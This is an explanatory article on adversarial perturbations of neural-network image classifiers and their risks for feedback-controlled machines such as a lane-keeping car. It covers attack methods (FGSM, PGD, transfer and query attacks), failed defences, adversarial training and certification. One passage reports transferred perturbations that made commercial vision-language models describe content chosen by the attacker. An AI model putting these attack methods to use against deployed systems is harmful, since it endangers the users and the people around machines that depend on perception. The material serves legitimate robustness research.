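# Adversarial perturbations of deep neural networks, and why feedback control can make them more dangerous

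## Neural networks, small input changes and feedback control

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning system's input, usually too small for a person to notice, that is designed to make the system's output wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph. These classifiers are nearly always deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer.

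Networks of the same kind now help to steer machines. A network may estimate from camera images where a car is in its lane, or how far a drone is from a wall. The machine moves in response to that estimate, which changes the next camera images. Engineers call this feedback, and they were building feedback devices, such as the governor that held a steam engine at constant speed, long before anyone trained a neural network. Feedback control and neural networks developed as separate subjects, and each has its own vocabulary.

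### A trained network as a function

After training, a network is a fixed function that takes in many numbers and outputs a few. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue brightness value for every pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, another widely used collection, have 3,072 numbers each. The network multiplies these numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and repeats this layer after layer. A classifier outputs one probability for each category, and its "confidence" is the probability it assigns to the category it picks. A network can also output a single number, such as the distance in metres between a car and the centre of its lane.

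Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and the training algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction by computing a gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when only that weight changes. The same calculation works with the weights held fixed and the input varied. The gradient then has one entry per brightness value, which measures the network's sensitivity to that value.

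A toy network with two inputs and the output f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ shows why this is useful to an attacker. Its gradient is (2, −3). Raising both inputs by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. Raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.5, five times as large an effect from changes of the same size. In general, for a small change η to an input x,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · η

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". For the toy network the formula is exact. For a deep network it holds only close to x.

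Whether a change is small depends on how its size is measured, and mathematicians call such a measure a norm. Two norms are used most in this field. The largest-change norm, written L∞, is the biggest change to any single brightness value. The Euclidean length, written L₂, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The two can give very different results. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is 1/255. Shifting every one of the 150,528 values by one step gives a largest change of about 0.004, which nobody would see, and a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Turning a single black pixel white gives a similar Euclidean length, about 1.7, but a largest change of 1, the whole scale. A claim that a network withstands changes "of size 0.03" is therefore meaningless unless the norm is specified. Neither norm measures what people notice. Sliding a photograph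 sideways by one pixel produces a large change by both norms, but a viewer would miss it.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated norm. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the attacker's task as making the network's most probable category for x + η differ from the correct one while keeping the norm of η at or below ε. They use the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a maximum change of 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

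The gradient describes sensitivity at one input, while a Lipschitz constant limits sensitivity across all inputs. It is a number L such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount. The toy network has a Lipschitz constant of 5 under the largest-change norm, so changing each input by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. If engineers knew that a lane-position network had a small Lipschitz constant, they could calculate in advance the maximum error, in centimetres, that a given perturbation budget could cause.

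The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. If this bound is small, small perturbations cannot change the output much. A large bound doesn't prove that they can, because the worst cases of the separate layers may never occur together.

### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. By 2004, spammers were getting past filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Deep networks surprised people because very small changes to the input could fool them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would produce it. AlexNet labelled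 the altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness steps.

Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool the network. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Far smaller changes, chosen to make the network fail, reduced its accuracy to zero. They also computed a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, and these bounds allow a change to grow from the first layer on. The altered images misclassified as ostriches prove that adversarial examples exist; for the reason given above, the bounds are only consistent with that.

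The picture that made the subject famous appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers started with a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They used the gradient of the cost to decide whether to raise or lower each input value, then changed each one by 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two photographs look identical to a person. The pattern of changes on its own looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

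Two details of the panda example matter for machines that move. First, the network assigned much higher confidence to the wrong answer than it had to the right one, so a downstream program that accepted only high-confidence outputs would have let this error through. Second, the change was only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers made it on the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and it was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore have erased the attack. A camera also rounds its readings, so an attack through the lens has to survive that rounding.

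Salvatore and colleagues judged in March 2026 that, after more than a decade of work, neural networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision. One ordinary network in their experiments classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% under attacks with a budget of 8/255. Networks trained specifically to resist such attacks do better but still fall far short of human vision.

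### A car that keeps its lane

Suppose a car steers itself down a straight road using one forward-facing camera. The car is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. These include its sideways distance y from the lane centre and its heading θ, the angle between the car and the road. Speed is also part of the state, but the car can hold it constant. The camera is the sensor. It produces an image, and a perception network estimates y and θ from the image, since the camera does not measure them itself. The controller, usually called a policy in machine learning, is the rule that turns those estimates into an action, the steering angle δ.

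Åström and Murray, in their textbook on feedback systems, describe a car's motion with a "bicycle model", which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another and assumes that the tyres do not slip. For small angles, and measuring position at the rear wheels, it reduces to two equations:

dy/dt = vθ  and  dθ/dt = (v/b)δ

where v is the speed and b the distance between the axles. The heading sets how fast the car drifts sideways, and the steering angle sets how fast the heading turns.

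Suppose a car with axles 2.7 metres apart is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), pointing straight down the road but 0.30 metres to the right of the lane centre. The camera takes an image, and the perception network returns "0.30 metres right, heading zero". The controller responds by steering half a degree to the left. A tenth of a second later, the car has moved sideways by less than a centimetre, but it has turned by about 0.37 degrees and is drifting left at 13 centimetres per second. The camera takes its next image from this new position and angle, so the lane markings fall on different pixels, and the network's second input therefore depends on its first output.

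That dependence makes the arrangement a closed loop. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, a fly's wings move its body, the movement changes what its eyes see, and the new view governs the next wing stroke. They warn that cause-and-effect reasoning gets tricky in such systems because each part influences the other, and that engineers have to analyse the loop as a whole.

Without the feedback connection, the system runs in open loop, meaning that the controller acts without measuring the results. *Introduction to Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives the electric toaster as its everyday example of an open loop and a person steering a car with their eyes open as its example of a closed loop. If the lane-keeping car loses its feedback when its heading is one degree off and its wheels are straight, then according to the equations it drifts sideways at 35 centimetres per second. After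 five seconds it is 1.75 metres from where it should be, about half the width of a lane.

A closed loop is stable if, in Åström and Murray's phrase, "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". For example, a gust of limited strength pushes a car a limited distance. But the bound on the error can be wider than the lane, so a stable car can still hit something.

Plants differ in how much they depend on the controller. Some, such as a hanging pendulum, return to rest without one. In an open-loop unstable plant, deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. The lane-keeping car is a mild case, because a heading error makes it drift at a steady rate. A pendulum balanced upright is a severe case. It falls faster as it tilts, and for small angles the tilt grows exponentially. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was also unstable, and it could fly only because its pilot corrected it continuously.

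Feedback can also cause problems that the plant did not have, even when the perception network makes no errors. Suppose the car's controller uses only the sideways distance from the lane centre and applies half a degree of steering for every 0.30 metres of error. When the car reaches the centre it is still pointing left, so it overshoots, and according to the equations it weaves from side to side indefinitely, about once every three seconds. If the controller also uses the heading, it can straighten the car before it reaches the centre, and the weaving dies out. If the original controller acts on images that are a tenth of a second old, the weaving roughly doubles in width every three seconds.

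Another drawback of feedback, according to Åström and Murray, is that it lets sensor errors affect the plant's motion. Engineers usually treat these errors as noise and filter the signal to reduce it. A perception network also introduces sensor errors that an adversary can choose.

When a classifier mislabels a photograph, the error does not change the next photograph it receives. When the lane-keeping car's network misestimates the car's offset by 0.30 metres, the controller steers to correct an offset that does not exist, and the camera takes its next image from the wrong position. If the network estimates the offset correctly from that image, the controller steers back. If the estimate is wrong again, or the correction comes late, the car can drift further off course. The outcome depends on the plant, the controller, and whether the perturbation still works from the car's new position.

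## How adversarial perturbations are found, measured and trained against

To make the lane-keeping network misjudge the car's position, an attacker must find a perturbation that has this effect. There are too many candidates to try them all. Even if each brightness value in a small CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations, a number with 925 digits. The gradient makes the search practical because a single calculation shows which way to move every value.

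### One gradient step, then many

Where training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, an attacker raises it by adjusting the input:

maximise L(f(x + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, f the network, x the original image, y its correct label and η the perturbation. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. Computing the gradient of L with respect to the image requires access to the network's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

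Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda with the simplest approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each brightness value by ε in that direction. The sizes of the entries can be ignored because the largest-change norm limits each value separately. Moving one value less doesn't allow another to move more, so each should move as far as it can. If the loss were exactly linear, no perturbation within the budget could do better. In the toy network, which is linear, the same rule gives the change of 0.5 from the earlier example.

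One big step can miss the maximum loss because a deep network's loss is curved. Suppose that changing a single brightness value by η gives a loss of 5 − (10η − 1)², that the network errs once the loss passes 4.5, and that the budget for the change is 0.3. The loss starts at 4 and is rising, so FGSM moves the value up by the full 0.3. But the loss peaks at η = 0.1 and falls to 1 by η = 0.3, so the attack makes the right answer more probable. Two steps of 0.05 would have reached the peak, where the loss is 5 and the network errs.

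Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the small steps. Madry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

where α is the step size. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget, takes a small FGSM step, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to exactly ε. It also keeps brightness between 0 and 1. Then the attacker computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) uses 100 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. A single run can get stuck on a minor peak, so careful evaluators restart from several random points and count the image as lost if any run succeeds.

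In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and minimises the loss for it, as Szegedy and colleagues did with "ostrich". If the network outputs a distance instead of a label, the attacker can push the output up or down. This is arguably worse for a machine that steers by the output, because the attacker chooses the direction of the error.

### Attacks from outside, and one pattern for every image

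Keeping a network's weights secret gives only limited protection. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that perturbations computed on one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker without the weights can therefore train or download a substitute network, compute perturbations on it, and send the perturbed images to the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), and digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96% and 89% of the perturbed images, respectively.

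Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants one specific wrong label, since two networks can misclassify the same image but give it different labels. It also depends on the choice of substitute network. The subtitle of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers", suggests that training a network to resist perturbations can also make it a better tool for producing them.

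The other black-box method is to query the target and observe its outputs. Estimating the gradient of an ImageNet-sized input by changing one value at a time would take 150,529 queries for a single step, so practical attacks use methods that need fewer queries. Square Attack, for instance, works without a gradient by changing randomly placed squares of the image and keeping the changes that raise the loss.

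The perturbations described so far were each computed for a single image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single patterns that work on many images. They added a pattern to each photograph in a set and adjusted it whenever the network still gave the original label. The finished pattern changed no value by more than 10 brightness steps out of 255, yet it altered the label on roughly 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. A moving camera never takes quite the same image twice, so an attacker without a universal pattern would have to compute a new perturbation for every frame before the controller acted on it. A universal pattern removes much of that difficulty, at least for an attacker who can write to the image data, though introducing a pattern through the lens is harder.

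### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that an image isn't robust, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might have worked. The measured figure can therefore be too high but not too low, and it falls as attacks improve.

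*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for an ImageNet ResNet-101 that its developers had trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. The network classified 71.0% of images correctly when they were unperturbed, 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD, and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. PGD alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least four points, and 42.2% is still an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it further.

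Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

### Defences that failed

Upper bounds mislead most when a defence stops the usual attacks without making the network more robust. Defensive distillation, proposed in 2015, trained a network on another network's output probabilities. This left gradients too close to zero for existing attacks to use, and their success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities to search for the smallest perturbation that would change the label, and their attacks succeeded every time.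 The next year they got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then found that much of the field had the same problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradient missing, random or useless. For example, rounding the brightness values turns the network into a function made of flat steps, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the inputs that fool the network still exist. An attacker can get around the rounding by treating it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient, and around a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training was one of the two defences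 that did not depend on obfuscated gradients.

After this, reviewers began to expect adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of how the defence works. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers of many of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks themselves, so designers are probably not the best people to attack their own work.

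Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) does not rely on designers to choose its settings. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a white-box attack that looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and Square Attack, which still works when gradients are flat. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, scores networks with AutoAttack, and its organisers note that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original publications. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, since defences can be tailored to a fixed test. Before the main test, *Auto-ART* compares white-box with black-box results, which takes little compute. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot, so if the black-box attack does much better, the gradients are probably misleading.

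Defences of this sort still appear. "Ensemble everything everywhere", proposed in 2024, combined a network's predictions from several layers and image resolutions. A rebuttal, *Gradient masking all-at-once*, appeared within months.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training has held up where the others failed, and the idea behind it is plain: attack the network while it learns, and train it on the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

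minimise over θ the sum, over all training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), of [ maximum over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + η), yᵢ) ]

where θ stands for the weights. The inner part is the attack from the start of this section, and in practice the training program runs a few steps of PGD to approximate it. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the weights move to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. As the weights change, the old perturbations stop working, so the program has to compute new ones for every batch.

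Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. To shorten it, they do most of the training on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then finish with a short run on full-size images with a three-step attack. In their trials, also using three attack steps in the first stage gave no extra robustness.

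Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with standard networks of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a loss of about ten points for a newer family of networks. A car using a robust network would give up some accuracy on ordinary frames in return for protection on the rare frame that somebody has attacked. Robust networks are also less confident. Salvatore and colleagues report that these networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many standard networks.

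### The best results so far, and what scale has bought

When Bunzel reviewed RobustBench in July 2026, the top networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). They took the leading existing adversarially trained networks and added a filter that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, on the theory that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues had reported a higher ImageNet figure from a much larger network, measured in their own AutoAttack run.

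| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% | Salvatore and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 with filter | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarially trained Swin-L with filter | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarially trained ViT-g/14, one billion weights | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

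Going from 0% to 75% is real progress, but the best CIFAR-10 network still gets a quarter of images wrong under a change of eight brightness steps, and the ImageNet figures are for a change half that size. The last percentage point or two is also less certain. Amini and colleagues point out that no gradient passes through their filter for values near the average, which is why they add it after training. Flat regions like that misled earlier evaluations. AutoAttack's black-box component gives some protection against the same mistake, though less than a determined adaptive attack would.

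The evidence shows that scale narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and that it takes much more computation. Wang and colleagues gained 11.4 points on ImageNet with a network five times larger than earlier robust ones, trained on about a thousand times more images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack. Assuming they used the usual budget of 4/255, that is an improvement of half a point in nearly two years. Bunzel found no network newer than 2024 on the RobustBench leaderboard.

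In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how high robust accuracy can go. They fitted curves relating it to network size and to the amount and quality of training data. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 74%, and the curves predict slow growth towards a plateau near 90%, with large improvements impractical through scale alone. They then showed people some of the perturbed images that had fooled the network, and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%. At 8/255, some attacks change these tiny pictures so much that they no longer look like their original labels, so it makes little sense to count the network's answers as errors. A realistic target on this benchmark is therefore about 90%, which leaves a gap of about 16 points rather than 26.

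The gap may be wider than that. Many top CIFAR-10 networks learned from huge sets of synthetic images, and Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, suggest that these images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate scores. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested networks against random noise, masks, weather-like corruptions and changes of artistic style. Ten times more data cut the success of these attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger network cut it by about 13.4%. These results are little evidence of how well networks resist perturbations computed to defeat them.

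### A guarantee for one image

A better attack could lower all the robust accuracies above, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, which is a mathematical proof covering every perturbation in a stated set. The certification method that scales best to large networks is randomised smoothing, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the network, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every brightness value. Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by η shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If η is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning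 label cannot lose much of its share. In the worst case the share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖η‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function behind the usual tables of the bell curve. The label is safe while this stays above one half, which holds whenever

‖η‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so it applies to networks of any size. The user can't know p exactly and estimates a lower limit for it from the sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated statistical confidence, such as 99.9%.

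The radius is a Euclidean length, which severely limits the guarantee on large images. Shifting a whole ImageNet image by one brightness step is a change of length about 1.5, which falls outside the guarantee in the example. A budget of 4/255 allows lengths up to 6.1. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the noise with an image-generating network before classifying. A radius of 0.5 is still less than a third of the length produced by turning a single black pixel white.

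Time is also a problem for a moving machine. A tight certificate can take tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, and the lane-keeping car takes a new image every tenth of a second. Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so the next image needs its own. The first certificate also does not limit where the car will be when it takes the next image.

### Vision-language models

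The networks in these benchmarks pick one label from a fixed list. Vision-language models, which take an image together with text and answer in words, can also be fooled, even though they learn from far more varied data. Stanislav Fort constructed adversarial examples for CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI network that scores how well an image matches a caption, within weeks of its release. Salvatore and colleagues have since generated images that look like noise to a person but match the caption "a photo of a bedroom" with a score of at least 0.6, when real photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple captions. This matters beyond CLIP because many vision-language models use CLIP, or a network trained in a similar way, to process images.

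Commercial models have also been fooled. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on several open CLIP-style networks and sent the images to closed models. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 described the attacker's chosen content instead of the real content more than 90% of the time. This was a targeted black-box attack by transfer, the hardest combination described above, although the budget was twice the CIFAR-10 standard. Newer models have replaced all three and were not tested, but it would be surprising if they had become robust as a by-product of other improvements. Standard training does not aim at robustness, and even a purpose-built classifier adversarially trained on a billion images was wrong on 29% of images when the perturbations were a quarter as large.

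## Explanations from linearity and high-dimensional geometry

Standard training does not aim at robustness, but this alone does not explain why a network that labels 95% of new photographs correctly has a misclassified image very close to almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. They thought the inputs that fool a network form rare pockets spread throughout image space, much as fractions are spread among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never a fraction, but there is always a fraction close by. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

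### Small changes that add up

A linear model's score is w · x, the weighted sum of its inputs, so a perturbation η changes it by w · η. The fast gradient sign method, which finds the worst perturbation exactly for such a model, changes the score by

ε × n × m

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. The budget for each input stays the same as n grows, but the total effect grows in proportion to n.

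Suppose a linear model estimates a car's distance from the lane centre, in metres, from a CIFAR-sized image. It has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each input can change by at most 8/255. A single input can then shift the estimate by only 0.3 millimetres, but if all 3,072 shifts point the same way, they add up to 0.96 metres. A 1.8-metre-wide car driving that far off centre in a 3.5-metre lane would have its wheels over the line. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical error is about 1.7 centimetres. The ratio between the two errors is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 here and would be 388 for an ImageNet-sized image.

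This explains why random noise does little damage and why training on noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network trained on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness scale, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A network trained on adversarially perturbed images misclassified 17.9%.

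Designers deliberately keep deep networks nearly linear because nearly linear functions are easier to train. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a straight line on either side of zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of one digit along its fast-gradient direction, the network's ten class scores changed in almost straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. It also suggests that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact image it starts from, which would help explain why universal perturbations exist.

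The linear account also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks trained on similar data both resemble the same linear classifier, they should have similar sensitive directions and make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep network and classified them with a linear model. On images that both got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored template, matched the deep network's choice 54.3% of the time. They conceded that linear behaviour did not explain all of the deep network's mistakes, or all of those that transferred.

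### Linear models that are not fragile

The formula above gives the change in the score, but an attack succeeds only when that change exceeds the score itself, which may also grow with the number of inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and tested it by training linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens, once on images of 28 by 28 pixels and once on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many inputs.

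They also constructed a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Every image in their toy problem has random static in its left half, and its right half is either all black or all white. The trained classifier has weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary between the two labels. This changes each of 5,000 pixels by half the brightness scale and produces an image that a person would also hesitate to label.

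Whether a linear model is fragile therefore depends on how its weights line up with the images. The Euclidean distance from an image x to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, where w is the weight vector and w · x is the score. If the weights follow the real difference between the classes, the products in w · x mostly have the same sign, and the score grows as fast as the attack's effect. If the weights are largely unrelated to the image, most of the products cancel and the score grows only with the square root of n, so the attack's effect exceeds the score by more and more as n increases. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition that covers both cases. A linear classifier has adversarial examples when an image lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary between the classes. Adversarial examples can exist even when the image lies further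 from the classifier's boundary, if the two boundaries point in very different directions.

How could training produce a badly placed boundary without losing accuracy? Tanay and Griffin's answer is that the boundary can tilt in directions where the data hardly vary. Take images described by two numbers, where x₁ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and x₂ never strays more than 0.01 from zero. The rule "cat if x₁ is positive" and the rule "cat if x₁ + 50x₂ is positive" both classify every image correctly. To fool the simpler rule an attacker has to change x₁ by 1, whereas a change of just over 0.03 in x₂ always fools the tilted one. No test on ordinary images would reveal the difference. (The neglected direction might also carry real information about the label, a possibility taken up by explanations based on training data.)

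Nonlinearity matters as well. Salvatore and colleagues object that if networks were as linear as the account requires, many small gradient steps would hardly improve on one large step, but in practice they work much better. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes. The linear account therefore explains well how an imperceptible change can have a large effect, but it is much weaker at explaining why training settles on weights that allow this.

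### Proofs for networks with random weights

Giving a network random weights instead of training it separates the effects of its design from those of training. In a linear model with d inputs, a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any given image x. The score is therefore only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, and the decision boundary lies at a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d from the image. With 3,072 inputs, that distance is 1.8% of the image's length ‖x‖, or two or three brightness steps per value for an image of medium brightness.

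Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that nearly the same distance is enough for deep ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. The network has a single output, whose sign is the label. They scale the image to length √d and show that, with probability approaching 1 as the dimension d grows, the output at the image is at most about √(log d) in size and the gradient's length stays above some constant throughout a neighbourhood of the image. Following the gradient for a distance of order √(log d) therefore changes the output by more than its own size and flips the label.

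Later work removed most of the restrictions on layer width. Bubeck and colleagues covered two-layer networks in 2021. In the same year, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered networks of any fixed depth whose layer widths do not differ too wildly. For any fixed image x and any small failure probability δ, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ a single step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and that the step need be no longer than

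c · √(log(1/δ) / d) · ‖x‖

The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers. The step works for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, which is that a random ReLU network is almost linear near any given image. But random weights do not always make a network fragile. If the depth grows quickly enough with the number of inputs, a random network gives almost the same output for every image, so perturbing an image does not change its label.

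These theorems apply to fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Most image classifiers have been convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, and proofs for them came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gave a short proof, but its bound on the perturbation's size shrinks with the number of channels per position instead of the number of pixels. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound allows perturbations larger than the image itself. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) lowered the bound to about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of inputs, which is essentially the smallest possible, and showed that one gradient step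 reaches an adversarial example within that distance with probability at least 95%. The proof assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. It also requires the number of channels, including those of the input, to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, and three-colour images may not meet this condition.

These proofs concern networks with random weights, so they may not apply to trained ones. An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, so "adversarial" here means only that a small change to the input flips the label. Training moves the weights away from random values and can make the network more or less robust. Adversarially trained networks are far more robust than ordinary ones built from the same kinds of layers, and a theorem about typical random weights cannot explain that difference. Bartlett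 and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones.

There is a little evidence that they do. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits, scaled so that every image had length 28 and the theory's distance ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1. For most of 1,000 test images, they found an adversarial example within a few units. This agrees with the theory to within an order of magnitude, but only on one easy task. The theorems are best read as evidence that most networks start out fragile, with no particular reason to expect ordinary training to change that.

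### Crowding in high dimensions

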